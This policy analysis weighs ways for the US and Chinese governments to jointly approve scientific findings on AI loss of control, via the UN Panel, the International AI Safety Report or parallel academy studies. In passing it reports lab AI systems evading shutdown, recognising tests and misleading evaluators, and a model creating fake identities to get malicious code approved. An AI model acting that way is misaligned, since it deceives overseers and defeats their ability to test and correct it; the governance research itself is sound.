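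The United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading models, have two members each, which together make up a tenth of the Panel. Germany is the only other country with two. This reassures other governments but leaves the Panel with few people who have inside knowledge of the US or Chinese government.

The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian and also chairs the Safety Report, and Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members can set up working groups as needed and consult outside experts informally.

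Each year the Panel must produce one report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. The co-chairs present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and other groups discuss how to respond to AI. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University. Bengio has defended separating the Panel's assessments from the discussion of responses, arguing that a panel that made recommendations would quickly become politicized.

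The General Assembly confined both bodies to non-military AI. The Panel can therefore assess how people might lose control of a commercial AI agent, but not of an autonomous weapon. It also could not address the subject of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

The General Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. The UN secretariat supports it from existing resources, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have contributed money or services. Since neither the United States nor China is a donor, neither could stop the work by withdrawing a grant. The secretariat's support is less secure because it depends on dues that member states do not always pay in full or on time.

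### Forty authors and four months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) held its first meeting in March and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The members reviewed existing research and ran no tests of their own. They split into seven working groups, covering subjects from AI science to human rights, and each member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. They met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said that writing the report took about a month and a half and that its figures only go up to May.

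In Madrid the members also agreed on what to do if one of them could not accept a conclusion. Each member would read the whole text at the end and either sign off on it or refuse. The Panel would print any refusal at the back of the report, but no member could block publication. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that nobody had refused (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

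According to the published disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. The American and Chinese members therefore agree in general terms, but an outsider cannot tell whether Kumar or Wang accepts a particular sentence.

The need for consensus also made the text more moderate. Ressa told the General Assembly that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Findings can evidently be weakened somewhat before any government is involved in the draft.

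### The findings of July 2026

The members found that AI's capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, the top score rose from 8 percent to 45 percent in 16 months. Many older tests are now so easy that they can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Models can also recognize some tests, which makes the results harder to trust. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

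A second group of findings shows that AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China about 15 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Most governments cannot inspect or adapt the systems that their citizens use.

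The members were positive about tools built for a single task, such as screening for eye disease in India, where clinics were ready to follow up. They were much less certain about AI's effect on the wider economy. Relative employment had fallen by roughly 15 percent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages.

Neither government would find much here that singles it out. The members used the same neutral tone to describe American dominance in computing and the success of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt.

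### The passages on loss of control

The Panel's firmest statements on loss of control are that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The Panel also wrote that evidence of violations is accumulating and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

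They went further in their chapter on agents, writing that the risk of losing control of one or more AI systems "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. They judged current oversight inadequate because it does not reliably catch systems that pretend to share their developers' goals, pursue hidden ones or behave differently when tested. They also thought developers' growing use of AI to build AI would make loss of control more likely.

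These statements are direct, but the members did not define loss of control, estimate its probability, give a time frame or rate their confidence. Because they gave no starting level of risk, "grows significantly" could mean a rise from negligible to small or from small to serious.

The supporting evidence is also thinner than the wording suggests. The Panel cited no study for its claim that the risk grows significantly. For its claim that control methods remain underdeveloped, it cited a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets people correct it. For its claim about models that lie and cheat to avoid a shutdown, it cited a 2024 survey. More recent research may well support these claims, but an official who wanted a reason to withhold approval could easily find one in these citations.

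The Panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and productivity and its use by non-state actors to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list. The members may have felt surer about that subject, or they may have offered the list only as examples.

Some of the strongest language came from the launch. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm "on its own". In the report, the members wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", followed immediately by examples of malicious use. The members signed off only on the report, so only its wording could be a candidate for approval.

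The full report due in 2027 could fix much of this. Before the Panel began work, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University argued in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that it needed a systematic way to rate risk that it could repeat every year. The preliminary report has no rating scale. A scale would let governments see whether the Panel thought loss of control had become more likely since the previous edition, and give them a precise statement to accept or reject.

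### Where the governments stop

No government has approved the preliminary report, and resolution 79/325 does not provide for government approval. The panel's members issue their reports themselves. The General Assembly appoints the members and can hear from the panel's co-chairs up to twice a year, but it does not vote on the reports. The Dialogue has its own co-chairs, who write a separate summary of the discussion after each Dialogue.

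The June briefing suggests that governments have little involvement in the drafting. Twelve days before publication, delegates were still asking what the report would cover, and South Korea's representative asked the Panel to share it before the Geneva meeting. The Panel states in the disclaimer that the report does not represent the official views of any government or of the UN.

Many governments prefer the Panel to be independent. France and Switzerland told the June briefing that its legitimacy or credibility depended on its independence, and China's representative welcomed the Panel and asked it to stay neutral and objective. Any approval step would take away some of that independence, so its benefits would have to justify the loss.

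### The council that the General Assembly left out

The UN could have built government approval into the Panel from the start. Its first draft of the resolution, in March 2025, proposed two tiers: an advisory committee of 40 people, elected by the General Assembly to serve in a personal capacity, and a committee of 20 experts. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested replacing the advisory committee with a council of 40 member states. They wanted to combine scientific rigor with political legitimacy, and reasoned that governments would take more notice of a report if they had approved it.

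Under their plan, experts would write the annual report, and the council could change the text only by a two-thirds majority. Final approval would need the same majority if the council could not reach consensus. A state that lost a vote could add a dissenting footnote. The General Assembly chose a much simpler design. By June, a revised draft (UN General Assembly, 2025) already had a single panel of 40 individuals.

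| | Morse and colleagues' proposal | The UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | A committee of 15–20, plus working groups of 15–20 each | One panel of 40 |
| Working groups | Four, with subjects fixed in the resolution | As the members see fit; seven in 2026 |
| Role of states | A council of 40 states approves the experts and the annual report | The General Assembly appoints the experts; no state approves the report |
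| Changes to the text by states | Two-thirds of the council | None |
| Dissent | Footnotes by any state on the council | A note at the end by any Panel member |
| Current ties to industry | None on the expert committee; up to three people per working group | Allowed, with disclosure |

The voting rule would protect findings well. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so the United States and China would have to win over 25 other states to soften a sentence. But under the same rule, the council could approve a report over the objections of both. The footnotes would therefore matter more than the vote in establishing what both governments had approved. If both voted for a report and neither added a footnote to a finding, that finding would have the approval of each.

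Morse and colleagues recommended a norm of including leading AI countries on the council, because the Panel would not be credible without them. Such a norm could guarantee each country a seat, but the country could still decline to vote yes.

### The radiation committee

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation in December 1955, when fallout from hydrogen bomb tests was alarming people around the world. Its members are states, and each sends a scientist to represent it, usually with a few advisers. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the 15 original members, and China joined in 1986.

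The committee's staff and outside specialists draft long reviews of the evidence on radiation doses and their effects, using published research and data that governments supply. National delegations of scientists examine the drafts at an annual session, ask for changes and adopt the report by consensus, so governments have in effect agreed to the text before diplomats see it. The committee then submits the report to the General Assembly, which usually responds with a resolution about the committee's work, without changing the scientific findings.

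The committee's first report came out in the summer of 1958, while the Conference of Experts was meeting in Geneva. Soviet delegates wanted the report to call for an immediate end to nuclear testing, but the committee declined. A second large report followed in 1962, after the American and Soviet seismologists had split.

The committee had an easier job than the seismologists because no inspections depended on its fallout estimates. It also kept meeting, so the delegations could revise an estimate in the next report when new measurements arrived.

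A committee on AI risk could copy this design, but the UN Panel does not use it. Kumar and Palmer do not represent the US government, and Wang and Song do not represent the Chinese government. The radiation committee's consensus rule would also let either government block a finding, which Morse and colleagues' plan would not allow.

### Three ways to add approval

The simplest addition would be a General Assembly resolution on the Panel's next report, which would be a form of whole-text approval. The resolution would have to "endorse" the findings, because by UN convention "takes note of" implies neither approval nor disapproval. States would also need to hold a recorded vote to show which of them approved. A majority could pass the resolution without either power, and the United States might vote against it, as it did against the Panel's membership in February 2026.

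Governments could instead negotiate a short summary with the scientists, as they do for the IPCC. This would follow the advice of researchers from Carnegie and Oxford that the UN involve governments deeply. Officials would then have a stake in the wording, but the June briefing suggests they would also raise other priorities, which would compete with loss of control for space in the summary. At that briefing, the developing countries' group asked about financing and technology transfer, India wanted as much attention to opportunities as to risks, and China hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations, which the Panel is not supposed to make.

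A negotiated summary would probably also need new terms of reference. The General Assembly can consider whether to continue the current terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel. That review falls in the session that opens in September 2027, so the new procedure could hardly apply before the 2028 report. Before then, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance, but these will concern policy priorities, and a government could accept them without accepting any of the Panel's findings.

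The two governments could issue separate statements on the same day, each listing the Panel's findings that it accepts. This would not require a UN vote. Officials in the SI Dialogue could agree on the list beforehand without changing the experts' wording. Only findings on both lists would count as jointly approved. The governments would be tempted to choose the blandest findings, but everyone could see which ones they had left out.

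This route would work better with a text written for the purpose. The preliminary report runs to nearly 60 pages, covers deepfakes, farming and toys as well as loss of control, and gives no confidence ratings for its findings. The members could write a thematic brief on loss of control alone, with a definition, a few numbered findings and a confidence rating for each. The briefs they have announced are on other subjects, such as the environment, child safety and financial markets. But the Panel has offered to take on new tasks set by member states, and the United States and China could jointly request this brief.

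## The case for adding government approval to the International AI Safety Report

The strongest argument for using the Safety Report is that most of the science and consultation is already done, so the United States and China would only need a way to approve the result. It has covered loss of control since May 2024, whereas the UN Panel would have to write a brief on the subject from scratch. By February 2026 the Safety Report had appeared as an interim report, two full editions and two shorter updates, and nominees of about 30 governments had commented on the drafts.

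The closest published plan is the council of states that Morse and colleagues designed for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, but they intended it for the UN Panel. The case for government approval of the Safety Report therefore has to be built from how the report works and what its writers have found.

### The chair's final say

The report began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when the UK government, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair a study of the science of frontier AI. The report's principles followed in February 2024. The UK government took inspiration from bodies such as the IPCC but left out the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

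The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Officials wrote these rules for the first report and planned to review them before any later one. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the main principle, and its writers, led by Bengio, had "full discretion" over the content.

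More than 30 people wrote that edition. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A full draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, which is made up of the government nominees, and to senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, ran the process.

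Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, several of whom are senior officials. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on membership, members also promote the findings in their own countries. But they give only technical feedback and do not sign the report on behalf of their governments, and the panel does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach.

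Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but by 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No major Chinese developer was among them, and Chinese officials might reasonably ask why before approving the report.

The *International AI Safety Report* also has short Key Updates between editions. The first, published in October 2025, explained that AI can change significantly within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly publication (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A second followed in November.

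### Ireland's recorded dissent

If a nominee disagrees with a draft, the chair and the secretariat first look for consensus. If they cannot find it, the chair decides, and the nominee can have a differing view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland used this right in May 2024. His objections appear on a page headed "Differing views" in the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). He thought the report's tone was too negative. Although the report called AI's future open, he worried that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever people did, and that policymakers might take less notice as a result. He also asked for more on AI's effects on society and on human rights assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission.

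Seoighe could not make Bengio change the tone or delay publication. Ireland did not withdraw over the disagreement; Seoighe was still on the panel in July 2025.

The Irish nominee's note also shows a limit of this method. He complained about general tone, so readers cannot tell which findings he doubted, if any. In a jointly approved assessment, a government would have to attach each objection to a particular finding so that readers could tell what it had accepted.

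### Washington's absence in 2026

Both governments took part at first. In 2024 the American nominee to the panel was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department, and China's was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In July 2025 Zeng was still on the panel, and Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, held the American seat.

The edition published on 3 February 2026 lists nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The list includes China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had not backed the report, saying its officials had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the officials objected to the findings or were withdrawing from another international project.

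This is a serious problem for the case. Government approval may be all the report formally lacks, but the United States, one of the two governments that would have to give it, has stopped putting its name to the report. American scientists did stay involved, and people from Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped write the 2026 edition. The refusal also came seven months before the United States agreed to the SI Dialogue, so it may not predict how American officials would treat a text they had requested jointly with China.

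The International AI Safety Report has no permanent host. In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until a long-term international host was agreed, and it expected talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact and among national AI safety institutes to inform the choice. We found no public decision on who will host or fund the next edition.

The search for a host would be a good time to add an approval step, because governments will have to discuss the rules anyway. A new host might also make approval easier for China. British officials help to run the secretariat and the British state owns the copyright, and China may dislike having to approve a text with these ties to a close ally of the United States.

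### The 2026 findings on control

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops subjects such as copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. It keeps a section of about eight pages on loss of control, which it classifies as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. This should help with approval, because a finding about malfunctions is not an accusation against either country.

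Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This finding would matter most to the two governments. Developers rely on tests to find out whether a model might escape human control, although recognizing a test does not mean a model has escaped.

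The October update reported that a small number of studies had found models that recognized an evaluation and misled the evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives. Nearly all of this behavior occurred in laboratories, and Bengio and colleagues considered the implications for ordinary use highly uncertain.

AI agents were also working for longer without help. In early 2026 they could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models can reliably complete much longer tasks.

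The International AI Safety Report has made cautious claims about probability. The interim report listed society losing control of general-purpose AI among the risks that could emerge, and noted that researchers disagreed about how likely it was. Both governments could accept a sentence like that. An official who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can still agree that experts are divided on the question, or that models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested.

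The February text is already too old to approve as it stands because it came out before the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of June and August 2026. A Key Update on loss of control could cover both incidents and would be short enough for officials to read closely. The writers have produced such updates before.

### Three versions of an approval step

Suppose the writers produced that update, with ten numbered findings. One of them might read: "Models increasingly recognize tests, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities." The two governments could approve the update in any of these ways:

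| | Line-by-line approval | Whole-text approval | Publication with reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | The writers, who then negotiate each sentence with officials | The writers | The writers; each government adds its own reservations |
| Who can block | Either government can block a sentence; the writers can refuse wording that the evidence does not support | Either government can withhold approval, but neither can stop publication | Nobody |
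| If one side refuses | The sentence disappears from the approved text but stays in the writers' own version | The text appears with only the other government's approval | The finding appears unchanged, with the refusal and the reasons beside it |

Line-by-line approval would commit the governments most strongly to the text, since their officials would have shaped every sentence. The two-thirds vote that Morse and colleagues proposed cannot work between two governments, because both would have to agree and each would therefore have a veto.

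The writers would need a veto too. In the example, an American official might ask for "some models" and a Chinese official for "American models". The writers could accept the first change if the evidence came from only a few systems, and they would have to reject the second if Chinese models did the same thing. Without a veto, they would be putting their names to whatever wording the two governments agreed on.

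This version would also be awkward for the other 28 countries with nominees on the panel. They stayed with the report in 2026, but they would have to watch while a government that had left it negotiated the wording. The chair could invite them to approve the text afterwards, provided they did not reopen it.

Whole-text approval would be much simpler. The writers would finish the update, and each government would have perhaps 30 days to accept or decline it. When Washington refused in 2026, outsiders never learned which findings, if any, American officials objected to, and the same could happen with whole-text approval. A government might also refuse the whole text because it objected to one finding out of ten, and then nothing would be jointly approved.

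The chair would try to avoid that by asking both governments in advance what they could accept. Officials would then still be negotiating the wording, but in private, and the writers would have no formal right to refuse their changes.

Publication with reservations would extend to governments the procedure for individual nominees that Seoighe used. Each government would accept or decline each finding and give a short reason when it declined. If the United States declined one of ten findings and China declined two others, both governments would have approved the remaining seven, and researchers would know which three needed more evidence. The reason for each refusal would appear next to the finding, unlike in paired statements on the UN Panel's findings.

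The weakness of this version is that a government could, with little consequence, decline every inconvenient finding or use its reservations to publish a long rebuttal. The rules could limit each reservation to about 50 words, require it to address the evidence and let the writers reply. The rules should also treat silence as a refusal, because otherwise a ministry that never read the text would appear to have approved it.

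Even so, reservations look like the best starting point. They produce a partial result when the governments partly agree, and the governments could try them without a new host or new rules. The British government publishes the report under an open license that lets anyone reuse the text with acknowledgment. Officials in the SI Dialogue could therefore take ten findings from an existing edition and publish their answers to them.

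### Whether approval would cost the report its independence

In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. Readers have more reason to trust a finding if no official could have removed it. If the US government had held a veto over the whole report in February 2026, the second edition might not have been published.

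That is a good reason never to make the full report subject to approval, but a weaker objection to approving a separate short text. The chair could first publish the writers' version of the short text under the present rules, then send it to the two governments. Anyone could compare the versions and see what officials had changed or refused. The chair would formally keep the final say over every word under whole-text approval or reservations, but would lose it for the short text under line-by-line approval.

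Publishing first would not remove all the pressure. Writers who knew that two governments would judge their findings in two months might soften those findings, and comparing the texts would not reveal this. Governments could also use nominations or money to influence the next edition, especially while its funding is unsettled. Researchers from Carnegie and Oxford have warned about this kind of entanglement between science and politics. One precaution would be to secure several years of funding from other sources before asking either government for approval.

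Independence from governments may not be enough to make the report look neutral in Washington. Bengio, its chair, has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence, a fear that Trump has dismissed. American officials could easily treat a text on loss of control as Bengio's personal opinion. But the report's contributors also include two Princeton computer scientists known for their skepticism about predictions of imminent superintelligence, Sayash Kapoor, who is one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, who is a senior adviser. If Bengio shared responsibility for the approval text with one of them, officials would find it harder to dismiss.

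## The case for parallel studies by national academies

Under this option, the US National Academies and one of China's academies would separately study the same questions about AI risk. Each would write its own report, and together they would write a short note on where the reports agree. Nobody appears to have published this proposal. The closest idea is from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS, who suggested "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese opinion.

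Each government would get its advice from an institution it already uses. American officials would not have to explain to Congress why Chinese scientists helped write a US report, and Beijing would not have to work within another country's framework. In the same survey, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined on its own.

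Drafting the studies separately also removes most of the bargaining. When the Geneva experts of 1958 settled on 160 to 170 seismic stations, diplomats could not tell how much of that number came from physics and how much from compromise. The figure would have been far more convincing if two committees that had never met had both arrived at 165.

Suppose, for illustration, that a committee has a one-in-five chance of endorsing a particular false finding. If two committees make their mistakes independently, the chance that both endorse it is 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 25. But committees that read the same papers share some mistakes. If half of each committee's risk comes from flaws in the literature that would mislead both, the chance that both endorse the finding rises to about one in nine. That is still lower than one in five, but the shared risk could be large because much of the published evidence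 on frontier models comes from American companies.

### How an American consensus study works

The National Academy of Sciences is a private, nonprofit society whose members elect new members. Congress chartered it in 1863 and requires it to advise the federal government. It runs studies with its sister academies of engineering and medicine.

The academies divide a study into four stages, according to a description reproduced by the EPA (2016), the US environmental regulator. A sponsor, often a federal agency, first works out the exact questions with academy staff. These go into a "statement of task", which the academies' governing board must approve. The statement sets the limits of the study, so bad wording could ruin a study of AI before the research began.

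The academies then choose a committee of volunteers with a range of views. The Office of Research Integrity's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1997) sets out the legal requirements. The academies must publish the members' names and short biographies, let the public comment, and do their best to avoid conflicts of interest or else disclose them. CSPI, an American consumer campaign group, once reported serious breaches of the rules on conflicts and balance in the academies' panels. Those rules would be even harder to follow in a study of AI, since many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them.

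In the third stage, the committee gathers evidence, deliberates and drafts its report. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency may not use the committee's advice if the government managed or controlled the committee. The White House could therefore help write the questions for the study, but it could not help draft the report that answers them.

Finally, the draft goes for review to outside experts whose names the committee does not know. One or two other experts judge impartially whether the committee has dealt with the comments. The sponsor cannot see the report until the review ends. The published report represents the position of the committee and the academies (National Academies, *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, 2017, front matter), not that of the government.

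The National Academies refuse projects for which the evidence is insufficient or which would require value judgments, according to their *Principles and practices that guide our work*. They might well refuse, for lack of evidence, to study how likely AI is to escape human control by 2035, but a study of how well current tests detect models that behave differently when tested should qualify.

### How China's academies advise the state

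The Chinese Academy of Sciences advises through its Academic Divisions, which date from 1955. The academy's *History* describes them as the state's highest advisory body on science and technology, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved their first 233 members. The divisions produce dozens of reports and suggestions a year, and the academy has published some of this advice in yearly collections since 2009.

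The Chinese Academy of Engineering is a ministry-level institution directly under the State Council. Its first listed duty is to carry out the Communist Party's theory, line and strategy, according to a budget document from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024). The academy's 2025 rules for strategic advisory projects show how it would probably handle a study of AI risk:

- Topics can come from the Party leadership and the State Council, from ministries, or from the academy's own members. The academy's Party group approves each project.
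- A major project normally involves at least ten academicians from three or more divisions.
- The team must normally send at least one report or proposal to the Party leadership and the State Council. It also writes a short version of about 3,000 characters.
- Teams should try to obtain a *pishi*, a written instruction from a leader or ministry in response to their work.
- The academy may release results "cautiously" and within a limited scope, subject to secrecy rules.

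The academy's branch in Guangdong province makes the fourth item a requirement. *关于开展2026年咨询研究项目申报工作的通知* (2025), the branch's call for proposals, requires every major project to win at least one favorable *pishi* from a national, ministerial or provincial leader. This provincial rule need not apply to a national study of AI, but it shows how dilution could begin without any negotiation with Americans, because a team that needs a leader's praise has a reason to avoid findings the leader would dislike.

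The American academies have more freedom, which makes it less certain that their government will listen to them. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they strongly endorsed the Energy Department's innovation arm, which the Trump administration had tried to eliminate or shrink. The administration might not heed their findings on AI. The phrase "a body it already trusts" therefore describes China's academies better than the American ones.

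### What would count as approval

Neither country's academies can approve a finding on their government's behalf. The American academies are outside the government, and even a Chinese institution of ministerial rank does not speak for the whole state.

| | US National Academies | Chinese Academy of Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Private and nonprofit | State institution of ministerial rank |
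| Who approves the study | The academies' governing board | The academy's Party group |
| Government control of the committee | Disqualifies the advice from federal use | The academy itself is part of the state |
| Publication | Normal, after external review | Optional and limited |
| What would count as government approval | A public statement from the White House accepting listed findings | A public statement from the State Council, or from a ministry acting for it, accepting listed findings |

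A government that commissions a scientific report may still not accept its findings. In 2001 the White House asked the US national academies for a study of climate science, which was written by a committee that Cicerone chaired (Cicerone, *Current State of Climate Science*, 2005). President Bush nevertheless continued to stress the uncertainties, according to the Mail & Guardian's *US scientists pile on pressure over climate change* (2005).

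A *pishi*, a leader's written comment on a document, is closer to approval but still falls short, because a leader might write "important, the ministry should study this", which gives an order without accepting the finding. The Americans also could not rely on an internal instruction they might never see.

The American and Chinese governments should both approve the list of agreed findings in the joint note, which could run to two pages. If Washington instead approved the American report and Beijing the Chinese one, they would have approved two different documents.

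### A mirrored design

The American study would need a sponsor. The academies want one that can act on their advice, and they avoid those that others may see as advocates for a particular outcome, which could rule out some of the foundations that fund AI safety research. A federal agency would be a better choice, but the academies' federal income has become less secure. In 2025 the Trump administration canceled many of their contracts, and the academies laid off staff. In China, the central government funds the engineering academy's advisory projects under the academy's general rules on advisory work.

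Both countries' academies have worked on AI, though not much on loss of control. The American academies published a study of AI and biosecurity in 2025. In the preface to a 2026 volume of its members' advice, the Chinese Academy of Sciences lists planning for AI's effect on scientific disciplines among its achievements. This treats AI as a research tool rather than a hazard. Each side would need to recruit loss-of-control specialists from outside its usual pool of experts.

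With sponsors in place, the work could go as follows.

1. **Common questions.** The academies agree on three to five questions, in English and Chinese, and each puts the same wording into its own mandate. The questions describe what systems do and avoid both "SI" and "AI", the terms on which the two September texts differ.
2. **Vocabulary.** A small joint group defines the 20 or so terms that the questions depend on. Where it cannot agree, it prints both meanings and gives each a separate label.
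3. **Evidence.** The academies agree on a core list of studies and one evidence cut-off. Each may add other material, including papers in its own language, but must mark it as an addition.
4. **Separate drafting.** The committees do not discuss their conclusions. They number their findings and use the same confidence scale.
5. **Exchange.** Both committees fix their findings on the same day, then swap them and send each other questions. They can still change their minds, but they keep the fixed versions for publication.
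6. **The joint note.** Two members from each side sort the findings into agreements, disagreements and answers that they cannot compare. They give a reason for each disagreement.

In the third step, a long shared list makes the reports easier to compare but also makes the committees more likely to repeat each other's mistakes. A short core list with marked additions seems the best compromise. A finding deserves more weight if both committees reach it partly from different evidence.

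Fixing each committee's findings before the exchange protects the main advantage of parallel studies. Otherwise one committee could quietly move towards the other's answer, and readers would mistake the result for independent agreement. If the findings from before and after the exchange were both published, readers could see which ones matched from the start and which matched only after discussion.

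The American academies keep all drafts of a report confidential, even after its release, so they would need to take care in exchanging unpublished results. They could invite a few Chinese scientists to serve as external reviewers, who already see drafts, or wait until the review ended and exchange only the numbered findings. The Chinese academy would need its own clearance to share unpublished results.

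This design still requires some negotiation because four people must agree on the note. But they would be sorting existing findings, and any finding left off the agreed list would still appear in full in its original report.

### How two honest studies could talk past each other

If the academies skipped the second step and simply asked, "Has loss of control of AI occurred?", they might mean different things by "loss of control". In their Track 2 dialogue, Brookings and Tsinghua chose to write separate glossaries so that each could see what the other meant. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025) records that at one round in Munich, the two teams exchanged 20 terms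 for AI risks and each defined nine of them.

The American experts define loss of control in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024, since updated) as a context in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The Chinese definition comes from Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed that loss of control occurs when either the system fails to follow human-intended objectives or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Li also includes a type that Americans would hardly expect under this heading, which is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because terrorists could obtain that knowledge through AI.

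The two definitions sort the same events differently:

| Event | Loss of control under the Brookings definition? | Under the Tsinghua definition? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks its instructions and its operator stops it within minutes | Probably not | Yes |
| An AI agent keeps running after its operators try to stop it | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot teaches a terrorist to make a chemical weapon | No, this is misuse | Yes |

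The two committees could reach opposite conclusions about the Anthropic model that created fake identities to get malicious code approved. The American committee could report that loss of control had not occurred because it found no sign that people had struggled to stop the model, while the Chinese committee could report that loss of control had occurred because the same record showed that the model had departed from its intended objectives. Newspapers would then announce a split between the two countries' scientists, even though they agreed on every detail of the incident.

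It would be worse if the committees only appeared to agree. Both might write that "loss of control is a growing risk", but the Americans might mean agents that evade oversight, while the Chinese might partly mean terrorists using AI for help with chemistry. Both governments could approve that sentence and later discover that they had promised to watch for different things.

A glossary would not solve all of this, because researchers within one country disagree too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that some use "loss of control" to mean the sudden breakout of a powerful system from a laboratory, and others a gradual loss of human influence. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who write about the subject at length do not first define control. Official texts complicate matters further. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in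 *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes a future AI that develops self-awareness and competes with humanity for power. A Chinese committee might feel obliged to assess that scenario, while an American one would probably leave self-awareness out.

The committees could solve this by replacing the single question with several plain ones that they can answer without the term "loss of control". They could ask whether the system acted against its instructions, whether its operators could stop it and how long they took, and whether it gave anyone dangerous knowledge.

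### What earlier joint work produced

The most encouraging precedent is a dictionary of nuclear terms. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms-control scientists decided to compile it in 2006, after meeting for almost 20 years. The Chinese group belonged to the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, not to either academy, although some of its members and reviewers were academicians. The US Energy Department sponsored the American work.

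The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, published in 2008, contains about 1,000 terms. Most needed only a translation. Some needed a common definition because one word had several possible equivalents in the other language. Others had different meanings even within one language, so the glossary lists the alternatives. Six American and ten Chinese reviewers checked the draft through separate procedures.

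The National Academies credit the project with leading to a glossary of key nuclear terms that the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented together in 2015, seven years after the scientists wrote their own text. Definitions are much easier for governments to approve than findings about danger. But the method has worked for definitions, which the mirrored design needs first.

In 2001, 16 academies, including China's, signed the Royal Society's joint statement *The Science of Climate Change*. The US academy declined to sign because it was preparing its own report for the Bush administration. A parallel design would have suited the US academy better, since it could have finished that report and then compared its findings with those of the other academies.

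In June 2005, after months of negotiation, the US National Academy of Sciences signed a statement on climate change with ten other academies, again including China's. The signatories said the science was clear enough to justify action and asked world leaders for cost-effective cuts in emissions, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS joins science academies across the world in urging world leaders* (2005). The statement put pressure on President Bush, but it was advocacy as well as assessment, and neither the US nor the Chinese government approved it.

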